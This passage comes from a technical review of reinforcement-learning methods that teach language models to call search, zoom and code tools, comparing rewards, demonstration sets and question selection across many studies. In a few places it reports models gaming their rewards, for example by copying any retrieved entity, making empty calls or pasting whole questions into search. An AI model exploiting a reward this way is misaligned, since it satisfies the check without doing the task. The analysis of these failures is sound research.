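The trained models searched more. On WebPuzzle, the test set that Shi and colleagues built, a model based on Qwen2.5 averaged 1.85 rounds of searching per question before reinforcement learning and 2.51 afterwards. Its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 37.6%. This comparison covers the whole of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra reward. Training on hard questions could have increased searching just as much without that reward, because searching again improved the chance of a right answer.

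*ReZero* (2025) takes a more direct approach and rewards the model for searching again after its first attempt, provided it then gives a final answer. On questions about the Apollo 3 mission, accuracy peaked at 46.88% with this reward and 25.00% without it. The difference is large, but it compares the best point of each run, which may be partly due to luck.

Rewarding repeated searches could lead a model to split one good query into several weak ones, or to search again after finding the answer. Whether this happens depends on the size of the retry reward relative to the reward for a correct answer. The retry reward makes most sense when the first search often fails and a second one often succeeds.

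### Paying for useful calls

A better reward would depend on what a call achieved. One way is to check the call against a known target. In the first stage of their training, Dong and colleagues scored a zoom by how well it covered the object named in the question:

score = 2TP / (2TP + 0.1 · FP + FN)

Here TP is the area of the object inside the crop, FP is the area of the crop outside the object, and FN is the area of the object outside the crop. Because FP has a small weight, cropping too much lowers the score less than missing part of the object. A crop that contains the whole object and is five times as large scores 0.83, while one that covers half of the object and nothing else scores 0.67. Selecting the entire picture when the object fills 1% of it scores only 0.17, so the model gets little reward for a call that doesn't narrow the view.

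Lowering the weight on FP from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy on a visual search test from 42.9% to 46.3% and tool calls per question from 2.13 to 3.20. For rotated pages, the model earned a point if it turned the image upright. For charts, it earned more the closer it drew a line or point to the correct position.

The full method scored 77.3 on rotated and flipped documents, compared with 71.1 for the DeepEyes-style bonus. The model averaged 3.4 calls per question during training. Dong and colleagues report corresponding averages of 1.0 for DeepEyes and 0.8 for Pixel Reasoner, which is consistent with bonuses that reward only one call. The comparison isn't exact, because their model also had more kinds of tools.

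Adding the same tool scores to the answer reward from the start lowered the score on rotated and flipped documents to 58.1, from 62.6 with the answer reward alone, and the model often went back to reasoning in text. The method worked only when training on the tools came first.

These rewards need someone to supply the right region, rotation or position for every training question. For search, it is easier to check whether the correct answer appears in the retrieved text, as Wei and colleagues did when they gave a reward of 0.5 for a successful search. This check can also be exploited. In the knowledge-graph runs by Sun and Kazakov, a model rewarded for using retrieved results ended up making one call and copying any entity it found.

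A reward for well-aimed tool calls can improve a model's aim without teaching it to use the results. CodeV's training rewards it for zooming into the right part of the image. But in 87.9% of cases where Zhao and colleagues gave it a crop that contained the object, it answered that the object wasn't there.

Ma and colleagues suggest rewarding calls that correct an answer the model would otherwise get wrong, and discouraging calls that make a right answer wrong. Feng and colleagues used a similar before-and-after test to assign credit. This kind of comparison encourages useful calls more directly than counting calls does, but it requires an extra answer from the model in every rollout, and that answer has to reflect what the model would have said without the tool.

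### Charging for calls

A penalty for each call discourages tool use. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each call subtracts 0.05. If one call raises accuracy from 35% to 38%, it lowers the average reward from 0.35 to 0.33, so training discourages the call even though it helps. The penalty can reduce unnecessary calls once a model uses its tools well, but if it is applied too early, it adds to the pressure that causes tool avoidance.

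A reward for answering correctly without tools has much the same effect. Zhao and colleagues add one, but only on questions where enough of the group's answers are right overall and enough are right without the tool. They combine it with a method that keeps choosing training questions on which zooming still helps. With both, the model used its tool in 88.8% of training responses at the end of training, compared with 99.4% without the reward.

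When they kept that reward but stopped selecting the questions, tool use fell below 1% by step 24. With well-chosen questions, the same reward had removed only a few unnecessary calls. Without selection, accuracy was 71.5% on HR-Bench 8K, compared with 77.3% for the full method, and 48.2% on ZoomBench, another test of small details, compared with 56.8%.

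## Demonstrations of tool use before reinforcement learning

A reward for tool calls has no effect if the model never makes one. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model, which its developers had already trained to write long reasoning before it answers. Their reward included 0.1 for each call to a code interpreter, but the model hardly called the interpreter at the start of training, and its average number of calls fell to zero. When they first trained the same model on 3,000 demonstrations of tool use, it used the interpreter actively during reinforcement learning and ended up more accurate.

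During this cold start, the model only learns to imitate complete solutions and gets no score for its own attempts. The reinforcement learning that follows determines which imitated behaviors last.

### What a cold start changes

A cold start teaches the model to write tool calls in a format the program can read. It also changes how often the model calls a tool and how often it is right when it does.

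Thinking models show why the second change can matter. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two of these models a Python interpreter and tested them on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.07 tool calls per attempt, and the 30-billion-parameter model made almost none. Yet having the tool available lowered accuracy from 54.3% to 50.3% for the smaller model and from 66.0% to 58.0% for the larger one.

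Demonstrations need to teach a model to call tools well as well as often, because the tool-use equation implies that frequent but poor calls could lead to the decline in tool use that the demonstrations are meant to prevent.

Accuracy can rise or fall immediately after the cold start. In *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), demonstrations raised a general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 40.9%. In *ASTER* (Zhang and colleagues), demonstrations lowered a 4-billion-parameter thinking model's score on the 2025 AIME from 72.7% to 54.6%. The thinking model already had a method that worked, which left more room for its score to fall.

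Pretraining data also seems to matter. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares base models pretrained with and without examples of tool use. After the same cold start, the model pretrained with these examples trained more stably during reinforcement learning and reached a higher level.

### Rewriting a solution or recording a teacher

Feng and colleagues made their demonstrations from written solutions to mathematics problems. Human experts and another model, DeepSeek-R1, first removed the bad solutions. An automatic rewriting step then replaced calculations done by hand with code and the interpreter's output. Finally, the researchers checked the format and discarded any rewritten solution whose answer was wrong.

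Rewriting written solutions to use code takes little work, because large collections of them already exist. The drawback is that people planned the original solutions without a computer. The rewritten versions show how to hand a calculation to a program, but they don't show someone choosing an approach because code is available, or changing the approach after a program fails.

Yu and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder, a model specialised in programming, as a teacher. They gave it 6,000 problems and a real interpreter, then kept 3,000 of its attempts, using a scoring model to select the best ones from two of their three sources. For search, *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) describes a cold start on filtered synthetic attempts, sometimes with several for the same question.

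Yu and colleagues then trained two models on each kind of demonstration and tested them before any reinforcement learning. On the 2025 AIME, a 4-billion-parameter general-purpose Qwen3 model scored 29.8% after training on the recorded demonstrations and 3.7% after training on ReTool's rewritten ones. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the scores were 18.2% and 5.2%.

The gap is large, but the two sets also contain different problems, so how they were made may not fully explain it. Training on either set left the 4-billion-parameter model below the 47.4% it originally scored without tools. It reached 70.0% only after reinforcement learning, so the score straight after a cold start is weak evidence of the final score.

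### More calls gave better results in ASTER

Zhang and colleagues tested how the choice of demonstrations affects later training. They started from one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model and gave it either no demonstrations, a new set of their own, ReTool's set, or the set that Yu and colleagues recorded (called DemyAgent after their model). They then trained every version with reinforcement learning on the same 17,000 mathematics problems.

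For the new set, they recorded attempts by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and kept 45,000 that had a correct answer and no failed tool calls. Most demonstrations in the two older sets contain only one or two calls, and fewer than 2% contain more than ten. The new set has many more long chains of calls.

The model that started from ReTool's demonstrations called its interpreter more at first, but its calls then fell to a low level and its accuracy soon stopped improving. The model that started from DemyAgent's demonstrations settled at about four calls per rollout. Neither became more accurate than the model with no demonstrations. The model that started from the new set kept calling the interpreter often and was the most accurate throughout.

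This comparison changes several things at once. The new set is about 15 times the size of DemyAgent's and comes from a different teacher. Zhang and colleagues checked one other possible cause, problem difficulty. Most problems in both their set (88.8%) and ReTool's (92.2%) were easy for the starting model.

A second experiment removes the difference in teachers. Zhang and colleagues divided their own demonstrations by number of calls, trained the model on each part, and then applied the same reinforcement learning. The numbers of updates below assume their usual six passes through the data in batches of 128:

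| Demonstrations | Number | Approximate updates | Rank on the 2025 AIME after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 9 calls | 4,000 | 190 | 1 |
| The whole set | 45,000 | 2,100 | 2 |
| At most 5 calls | 37,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| At most 1 call | 22,000 | 1,000 | 4 |

The smallest set gave the best result. The ranking of the four sets fits the number of tool calls better than the number of updates. Training on the smallest set took 190 updates, which changed the original model less than the 1,000 or more used for the other sets. That may have helped, but it can't explain the whole ranking, because more updates gave better results among the other three sets. The model trained on call-heavy demonstrations also kept a higher entropy during reinforcement learning, so its approaches stayed varied for longer.

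Zhang and colleagues built their final model from the 4,000 call-heavy demonstrations. After reinforcement learning, it scored 85.0% on the 2025 AIME, 12 points above the original thinking model and 30 points above its score after the cold start. With a longer output limit, it reached 90.0%. Anyone choosing demonstrations by the score after the cold start could easily have rejected these.

The number of tool calls still fell during the first stage of reinforcement learning, then levelled off. It rose again in a second stage, which allowed longer rollouts and left out questions that the model always got right. Zhang and colleagues interpret the early fall as the model dropping redundant calls. The share of calls that ran successfully gradually rose, although the demonstrations contained no failed calls to learn from.

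Training a model to make many calls has a cost if it can't make them later. Zhang and colleagues trained two copies from the call-heavy start, one with a limit of 10 calls per rollout and one with a limit of 50, and then varied the limit at test time:

| Limit during training | Accuracy with 2 calls allowed | Accuracy with 256 calls allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 calls | 51.5% | 77.7% |
| 50 calls | 32.3% | 83.0% |

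The second copy seems to have become dependent on its interpreter, which matters to anyone who pays for each call or has to answer quickly.

### Why ReTool's code use rose in one study and fell in another

Feng and colleagues used a reward that depended only on the answer, and they report that the share of responses with code rose to nearly 98% during reinforcement learning. This is the opposite of what happened with their demonstrations in the ASTER test. Programs also became almost five times as long and appeared earlier in the response, while responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000.

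One example asks for the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 no matter which one of its digits is changed to 1. The answer is the sum of the thousands digit and the number formed by the last three digits. Before reinforcement learning, the model worked through the remainders by hand and answered 629. Afterwards, it wrote a loop that tried the digits in turn, found 5694 and correctly answered 699.

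The model also learned to repair its code without demonstrations. In one response, a program failed because it used a function defined in an earlier block. The model read the error message, put the function and the program in a single block, and ran it again.

The starting models probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. The 32-billion-parameter model used by Feng and colleagues solved only 26.7% of the 2024 AIME problems before training. Reinforcement learning without code, after a cold start on text solutions, raised that to 40.0%, compared with 67.0% with code. The thinking model in the ASTER test started at 76.7% on the same problems without tools. Tool calls had much less room to improve on its direct answers, so the same demonstrations could easily have led to calls that helped one model and not the other.

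The studies also used different training methods (PPO for ReTool, GRPO for ASTER) and different model sizes. Code use doesn't always rise when the starting model is weak, since the small ReTool-trained model in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* hardly used its interpreter.

### Fewer calls gave better results in PRIOR

Hu and colleagues got nearly the opposite of the ASTER result. They made three sets of 2,000 demonstrations for their 7-billion-parameter vision model. Each set had 750 demonstrations of zooming, 750 of running code and the same 500 direct answers. The tool-using demonstrations contained one tool call each in the first set, two or three in the second and at least four in the third. The sets had roughly equal numbers of tokens, and the reinforcement learning that followed was the same for all three.

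The table shows what happened to tool use. The accuracy when calling is again a rough estimate, which treats direct answers as equally accurate with and without tools available:

| Calls per demonstration | Tool-use rate before → after reinforcement learning | Accuracy when calling, before | Accuracy without tools, before | Final accuracy, tools on / off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% → 75.0% | about 59% | 59.7% | 67.7% / 67.7% |
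| 2 or 3 | 58.5% → 20.8% | about 37% | 62.1% | 67.7% / 70.6% |
| 4 or more | 50.6% → 5.4% | about 24% | 63.5% | 66.2% / 68.9% |

Tool use declined more when the calls were worse at the start, as the tool-use equation predicts. After one-call demonstrations, calling a tool barely changed accuracy, and the model kept calling tools. After demonstrations with four or more calls, calling a tool lowered accuracy by about 40 points.

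The loss depended heavily on the task. On V*, the test of fine visual detail, the model first trained on call-heavy demonstrations scored 26.7% with tools and 79.6% without. On WeMath, a set of illustrated mathematics problems, its scores with and without tools were almost equal. Hu and colleagues allowed eight calls and 8,192 tokens per attempt, so some failures may have come from reaching those limits.

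Final accuracy with tools differed by less than 1.5 points across the three versions. The best score in the table came from the middle version with its tools switched off.

### Reasoning before each call

With the number of tokens held equal, a demonstration with more calls has fewer tokens for each call. The one-call demonstrations averaged 623 tokens of reasoning before the call, while those with four or more calls averaged 161 tokens per call. For code, the average was 991 in the one-call set and 134 in the set with four or more calls.

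Hu and colleagues suspect that this reasoning matters more than the number of calls. A model trained on many calls with little explanation may learn to call a tool without first working out what information it needs. Consistent with this, the average reasoning before the first call grew from 266 to 385 tokens during reinforcement learning in the version that started with call-heavy demonstrations. That average covers only the rollouts that still used a tool, which may also have involved different questions.

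To test the idea, they ranked the call-heavy demonstrations by average reasoning per call and kept the top 320 of the 2,000. This subset had a quarter of the original tokens, so they trained on it four times. The tool-using demonstrations they kept averaged 4.8 calls each, close to the original 5.0, but the reasoning before each call rose from 161 to 263 tokens. Final accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.8%.

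Several control runs help to separate the possible causes:

| Demonstrations | Final accuracy with tools |
|---|---|
| All 2,000 call-heavy demonstrations | 66.2% |
| 320 chosen at random, with the same mix of tools | 66.7% |
| Random choice, also matched for source, number of calls and length | 68.4% |
| 320 with the most reasoning per call | 69.8% |
| Those with the most reasoning in total | 65.2% |

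Training repeatedly on a smaller set added only 0.4 points. Matching the mix of examples added another 1.7, and choosing demonstrations by reasoning per call added the last 1.4. Choosing them by total reasoning made the model worse, probably because a demonstration can have a high total just by containing many poorly explained calls.

The 1.4-point difference supports the idea most directly, but it is less certain than it looks in the table. Hu and colleagues repeated the main comparison with three random seeds. The full set averaged 67.5% (standard deviation 1.1 points), and the filtered set averaged 69.6% (standard deviation 0.2 points). Filtering therefore seems to help by about 2 points, but a 1.4-point difference between single runs could be partly chance.

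Hu and colleagues also shortened the reasoning in the same demonstrations. They started from a larger filtered set of 720 and cut about half of the text before each call, keeping the opening sentences and the last one. Accuracy fell from 67.9% to 65.9%, even though they doubled the number of passes so that the model saw about as much reasoning. The cuts also removed the middle of the argument, so the test can't show whether accuracy fell because the reasoning was shorter or because it had a gap.

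The clearest benefit appeared when comparing scores with and without tools. Without tools, the model trained on the filtered set scored 68.6%, almost the same as the one trained on the full set. With tools, the filtered-set model's score rose by 1.2 points, while the full-set model's fell by 2.7.

In one example, the models were given a chart of revenue from four generations of mobile networks. The model trained on the full set took the 4G revenue, 540, as the total for the year, so its program divided by the wrong number. The model trained on the filtered set added up all four generations to get 815 before it wrote any code. A larger sample, judged by another model, showed a similar improvement in how the models used the results of their programs. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, the model used 41.9% of program results correctly when trained on the full set and 71.3% when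 trained on the filtered one.

Tool use still fell sharply in the model trained on this filtered set, then partly recovered in a longer run. More reasoning before each call seems to lead to better calls, but other factors must also affect whether a model keeps making them.

The small number of calls also makes the 1.2-point gain harder to interpret. If the model called a tool on about 5% of questions, as it did after the same number of updates in the longer run, the calls could explain the whole gain only if, on net, they changed nearly a quarter of those answers from wrong to right. Some of the gain may instead have come from changes in the model's direct answers when the prompt mentioned tools, an effect that Ma and colleagues found in other vision models.

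### A recipe for thinking models

Cheng and colleagues developed a full training method for models that already reason well without tools. The first step is to choose a teacher, and they compared two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7. Both scored 99.2% on the 2025 AIME with an interpreter, but GPT-OSS-120B wrote short pieces of code that built on earlier results, while MiniMax-M2.7 wrote longer, self-contained programs and used no code on a third of the problems.

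A 4-billion-parameter student trained on 16,000 attempts by the first teacher averaged 29.3 tool calls per problem. A student of the second teacher averaged 1.2 calls, wrote responses nearly twice as long and was less accurate. Cheng and colleagues argue that a small model can write short programs more reliably. The second student also trained on fewer examples of tool use, which may explain part of the difference.

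Next, they selected problems on which the teacher did much better with code than without it. Using these problems instead of random ones raised the student's score on HMMT, another mathematics competition, from 69.6% to 75.0%.

Training only on demonstrations with code made the student much worse at solving problems without tools. Its accuracy on BeyondAIME without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its responses reached the length limit. In one of them, the model wrote a Python program, made up the output and reasoned from it, and eventually repeated nearly the same line more than 1,500 times. Adding text-only demonstrations raised accuracy to 49.0%. Removing demonstrations longer than 16,000 tokens then raised the HMMT score with tools from 78.3% to 82.5%.

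Cheng and colleagues also found that the length of the cold start matters. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on the demonstrations and started reinforcement learning from copies saved after 1, 8 and 16 passes:

| Passes through the demonstrations | State of the model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes many calls, but often in loops or to no purpose | Collapsed |
| 8 | Uses the results in its reasoning | Improved the model |
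| 16 | More accurate than after 8 passes, but partly copies the teacher's quirks | Collapsed |

The copy saved after 16 passes had the highest accuracy, but it also had a larger mismatch between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the difference was about five times as large as after 8 passes. To choose when to stop, Cheng and colleagues looked at response length and at whether the model could solve a problem in any of several attempts, instead of relying on accuracy alone.

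Their reinforcement learning used difficult problems and did not reward tool calls. The 4-billion-parameter model called the tool more often as training went on and reached 96.7% on the 2025 AIME with code. Without code, it scored 79.2% on the AIME, a little below its original 82.5%, but improved from 54.3% to 58.5% on BeyondAIME. A model can therefore keep using its interpreter under an answer-only reward even when it still reasons well without one.

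### Why the studies disagree about the number of calls

ASTER and PRIOR differ in almost everything except the basic order of training:

| | ASTER | PRIOR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4-billion-parameter thinking model for text | 7-billion-parameter general-purpose model for images and text |
| Tools | Python that remembers earlier calls | Zooming, and Python that can't see the image |
| Questions | Competition mathematics | Photographs, charts and illustrated mathematics |
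| Call-heavy demonstrations | At least 9 calls | At least 4 calls, plus direct answers |
| Amount of training data | Differs between the sets | Roughly equal in tokens |
| Limits per rollout | 50 calls, at least 18,000 tokens of context | 8 calls, 8,192 tokens of response |

Hu and colleagues suggest that much of the conflict comes from how tokens are divided between tool calls and reasoning. They fixed the total number of tokens, so extra calls left less room for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues didn't, so their demonstrations could include many calls and still explain each one. On this view, both results could be correct, and a demonstration should include as many calls as it can properly explain.

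The task probably matters too. A long calculation can need dozens of steps that depend on each other, and Python does each of them exactly. A question about a photograph seldom needs more than a few crops, so a model that has learned to make five will often make some that don't help.

Another possible cause is the demonstrations' effect on how well the model answers without tools. A quarter of the demonstrations in PRIOR used no tool, and the model still answered well without one. The call-heavy demonstrations in ASTER all used code, and Cheng and colleagues found that this kind of training can ruin a thinking model's performance without tools. If that happened in ASTER, the model may have kept calling its interpreter partly because it could no longer answer well without it. Its poor score when allowed only two calls is consistent with this. But the results of Cheng and colleagues also show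 that a model can keep using its tool without losing the ability to answer well on its own.

Yu and colleagues add evidence that the quality of tool calls matters more than their number. Their strongest models reasoned for longer and made fewer calls than the weaker ones, and more of their calls succeeded (over 70%). This is only a correlation, since a more capable model may both plan better and solve more problems.

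An experiment could settle the question by starting from one model and varying the number of calls and the reasoning per call separately. For example, the demonstrations could have 1, 4 or 10 calls, each preceded by 150 or 600 tokens of reasoning. A demonstration with ten well-explained calls is much longer than one with a single brief call, so the researchers would have to equalise total tokens by changing the number of demonstrations. They would also need versions with and without direct answers, the same generous limits for every run, and several random seeds.

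Testing each version with tools on and off, before and after reinforcement learning, would show whether the model kept using tools because they helped or only because it had no other way to answer. Running the experiment on both mathematics and images would show how much the results depend on the task. If they depend mainly on the reasoning per call, ten well-explained calls should do at least as well as one in both settings, and ten brief calls should do badly.

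### Examples in the prompt

A model can also learn from demonstrations without a separate supervised stage. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put three worked examples of searching into the prompt during reinforcement learning. The model imitates their format but is trained only on its own rollouts. The researchers later cut the examples to two and then to none, so by the end the model has to search without them.

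This approach needs three examples instead of thousands. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the number of valid searches increased after the examples were removed from the prompt, so the searching didn't depend on them. The model averaged 49.1% exact match over five question sets, compared with 38.2% listed for Search-R1. The size of that gap is hard to interpret because the study names both live Google results and BM25 as its search engine.

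The reward also slightly favored searching. Answer correctness made up 80% of the reward and format made up 20%, and a response without a search lost a tenth of the format score. Skipping the search therefore lowered the reward by 0.02, a difference that GRPO's scaling can magnify.

The method is sensitive to the schedule for removing examples. When Ye and colleagues added a one-example stage between the two-example and zero-example stages, exact match on TriviaQA dropped from 75.4% to 20.8%. The model tended to stop after one or two searches, and they suggest that the extra stage taught it to stop too early. Such a large drop from one more gradual step is surprising, and repeated runs would show whether the schedule caused it.

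Ye and colleagues also taught an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to use code this way. It scored 64.1% on the 2024 AIME and 51.7% on the 2025 AIME, which they compared with 67.0% and 49.3% for ReTool. Feng and colleagues reported those ReTool scores for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, so the two results differ in model as well as method. A fairer test would train the same model with the same reward three times, once after a cold start, once with examples in the prompt, and once with neither.

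## Training questions that require a tool

A model can earn many of the rewards for tool calls by making an empty call and then answering from memory, but not on questions whose answers it doesn't know. If only the tool can supply the answer, an answer-only reward already favours using it.

In the tool-use equation, such a question has an accuracy without the tool, D, of zero:

dI/dt = I(1 − I)C

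The right-hand side is never negative, so tool use on this question can't fall. In the long run it reaches 100% if, at the start of training, the model sometimes calls the tool and is sometimes right when it does. An empty call earns no reward by itself, because the model still has to give the correct answer.

Questions that require a tool are hard to find because models differ in which answers they have memorized, and a model can learn an answer partway through training. Researchers therefore either screen existing questions against the model they are training or write new ones that it can't answer from memory.

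### Screening with the tool off and on

To screen a question, researchers sample several answers with the tool switched off and several with it switched on, then count the correct ones in each set. They keep the question if the model succeeds only with the tool. They repeat the test during training because the results change as the model learns.

*SAAS* describes this paired measurement for search. A question counts as NoSearch if at least two attempts succeed without searching. It counts as NeedSearch if none succeeds without searching and at least one succeeds with it. Every other question is Undetermined. With eight attempts of each kind, four invented questions might come out like this:

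| Question | Correct without search | Correct with search | Label | Strict screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | NoSearch | Drop |
| B | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 | NeedSearch | Keep |
| C | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | Undetermined | Drop |
| D | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | Undetermined | Test again later |

Dropping question C is probably a mistake. Searching raises its pass rate from 12.5% to 75%, so an answer-only reward would strongly favour searching. A looser rule, such as keeping any question on which the tool adds at least 50 percentage points, would keep both B and C.

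Small samples also miss some questions that the model can answer from memory. If the model recalls an answer 10% of the time, all eight attempts without search will fail in 43% of tests. With 32 attempts, that drops to about 3%, but the test takes four times as much compute.

*SAAS* labels questions to reduce needless searching, so it keeps all of them and varies the penalty by label. Every search on a NoSearch question lowers the reward, while on a NeedSearch question only searches beyond the fewest used in any correct rollout lower it. Undetermined questions and wrong answers carry no search penalty.

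These penalties begin only after the model's validation score stops improving. Applying them from the start cut searches from 1.13 to 0.95 per question but lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%. A fixed penalty for searching did even worse, and training collapsed around step 250.

The experiments also show why testing the questions once isn't enough. Between steps 100 and 300, the share of questions that the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3%. When the researchers labelled the questions only once, using the untrained model, final accuracy was 42.8% instead of 45.8%. A training set screened only once would presumably go out of date too. Consistent with this, zooming nearly disappeared when Zhao, Zhang and colleagues stopped reselecting their questions.

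*Traverse* (2026) describes testing new questions in two stages so that a search agent has to attempt fewer of them. Models without tools try each question first, and the researchers remove those that the models can reliably answer. The search agent then attempts each remaining question several times, and the researchers remove those it almost always or almost never gets right.

### Selecting by the number of attempts

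Song and colleagues chose the training questions for R1-Searcher by difficulty. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model a search engine and counted how many attempts it needed to get each question right. They labeled a question easy if it took fewer than 10 attempts, medium if it took 10 to 20, and difficult if it took more than 20. The main training stage used 3,648 medium and 4,500 difficult questions, and no easy ones.

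This selection probably removed many questions that the model could answer from memory, since those tend to take few attempts. But the model could search throughout, so the number of attempts measures difficulty, not the need for a tool. A question can take 25 attempts because the evidence is hard to find, the reasoning is hard, or the reference answer is worded unusually.

To test the effect of difficulty, Song and colleagues replaced the difficult questions with medium ones. The model trained on the easier mix searched less and wrote shorter responses. Its average accuracy over three test sets was 58.8%, compared with 60.8% for the model trained on the original mix. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

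The extra searches could mean that the model had learned to recognise hard questions, or that it had learned to search more on every question.

### Harder questions raise the general search rate

A set of runs with the Search-R1 recipe helps to separate these explanations. It covers eight versions of Qwen2.5, which differ in size, in whether they had instruction tuning, and in whether they trained with PPO or GRPO. Each version trained once on Natural Questions, where one search is usually enough, and once on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from more than one article. The average numbers of searches per question were:

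| Test set | Type of question | Trained on Natural Questions | Trained on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | One step | 1.29 | 1.48 |
| TriviaQA | One step | 1.29 | 1.43 |
| PopQA | One step | 1.34 | 1.55 |
| HotpotQA | Several steps | 1.56 | 1.79 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Several steps | 1.88 | 2.11 |
| MuSiQue | Several steps | 1.86 | 2.15 |

Training on HotpotQA added about 0.2 searches per question on every test set, including the easy ones. The models learned to search more often but learned little about when to search.

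Most of the models searched more on harder questions after either kind of training. On average, they made 0.46 more searches on multi-step questions than on one-step questions after training on Natural Questions, and 0.53 more after training on HotpotQA. This small gain comes entirely from the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, which made one search on every kind of question after training on Natural Questions but varied its number of searches after training on HotpotQA. Without this pair of runs, the two averages are almost identical.

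The choice of model mattered more. All the 7-billion-parameter models made 0.6 to 0.9 more searches on multi-step questions than on others, while the 3-billion-parameter base models made about one search whatever the question.

### Facts that the model can't have learned

An obvious way to make memory useless is to ask about recent facts. In *LiveSearchBench*, a small model without search could answer hardly any questions about facts from mid-2025, but the benchmark only tests models, so it doesn't show what training on such questions would do. The questions also become less useful over time, because newer models will have been trained on text that contains the answers.

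Invented facts don't have this problem. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained models to search fictional worlds. A program invents people, their families and their friendships, and fills in a template to write an article about each person. It then generates questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?", with chains of up to seven links. The program works out the answers from the same relationships, so they are always correct, and generating more questions takes almost no extra effort.

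Kabra and colleagues trained four models with GRPO on about 55,000 of these questions, scoring only the final answer. They then tested the models on six sets of questions, most of them about the real world. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the average score for word overlap with the reference answers rose from 25.5 to 48.4.

The researchers also trained the models on 55,000 real questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On three older test sets, which rely on the same copy of Wikipedia, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 56.7 after training on real questions and 52.2 after training on fictional ones. On three newer sets, training on fictional questions did better. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the real training questions mostly need one or two steps while the fictional ones need up to seven, and the newer tests also involve long chains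 of steps.

Two of the newer test sets allow a cleaner comparison because they ask structurally identical questions, one about real entities and the other about invented ones. A higher score on the real version suggests that the model is answering from memory. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored about 8 points higher on the real version. The gap grew to 11 points after training on real questions and fell to zero after training on fictional ones.

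The other models did not all respond as well. The published scores give these differences between the real and invented versions:

| Model | Before training | After fictional training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8.0 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 7.0 | 8.4 |

Fictional training removed the advantage of memory in the two Qwen models but had no clear effect on it in Llama and Phi, where the changes are small enough to be due to chance.

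The same models differed in how well they matched the number of searches to the question. The Qwen models increased their searches roughly in proportion to the length of the chain of relationships. Llama did this only up to a point, and Phi didn't do it at all. The wide range of chain lengths in the fictional questions may have helped, since HotpotQA offers less variety. But the results for Phi suggest that the right questions aren't enough for every model.

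Models could memorise the facts of a fictional world during training, because all the questions draw on the same set of people. Kabra and colleagues checked for this by testing the models on a new world of the same size. The scores were about the same, so the models had not just memorised the first world.

A model can learn to search badly even when the training questions require a search. In one variant, Kabra and colleagues added conditions to the questions, such as asking for a friend "whose hobby is reading". The models learned to paste the whole question into the search engine, because an unusual detail was often enough to find the right article. They stopped breaking questions into steps and did worse on real questions.

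Other groups use language models to build more elaborate worlds. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes 1,000 fictional environments, each based on a table of 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. A language model acts as the search engine and returns only results relevant to the current query, so the agent has to search several times. *SearchGym* (2026) describes a network of invented entities with Wikipedia-style pages and uses the search engine to check that an agent can find each link. This check guards against the missing evidence that Zhao, Ding and colleagues found in the standard Wikipedia copy.

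### Documents that contradict what the model remembers

Researchers can also keep a real question and change the evidence. *Search From the Start* (2026) uses such edits to test whether a model's answer follows the retrieved text. In one example, an edited passage puts Albert Einstein's birth in 1889 instead of 1879.

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, used altered documents for training. For some questions, they edited the passage containing the evidence to give a different answer, and accepted only the new answer. For others, they hid every passage they could find that gave the answer, and expected the model to decline. Their main aim was to stop models from believing a false claim just because many pages repeat it, so in further variants they added false copies and left the original evidence intact.

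Their reward also makes remembered answers less valuable:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gives the right answer after retrieving the evidence | 1 |
| Gives the right answer without retrieving the evidence | 0.25 |
| Declines when the evidence is hidden | 1 |
| Declines when the evidence is available | 0 |
| Gives a wrong answer | −0.1 |

The model can also earn up to 0.45 for retrieving the evidence and the pages that lead to it, whatever it answers. A model that answers 1879 from memory loses 0.1 if the evidence has been changed to 1889, and earns only a quarter of the full reward if the evidence is unaltered. This discount seems to matter mainly when other pages repeat the right answer, because the model can then answer correctly without reaching the original evidence. With eight such pages, the model found the evidence in 31.3% of attempts under the full method and 26.3%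 in a single run without the discount. Yang and colleagues found no clear difference when the eight pages repeated a false answer.

The full training had a larger effect. When Yang and colleagues added eight pages repeating a false claim, a 7-billion-parameter model with the full training changed 28.9% of its previously correct answers to the false one. The same model trained on the same questions with an exact-match reward changed 67.7%.

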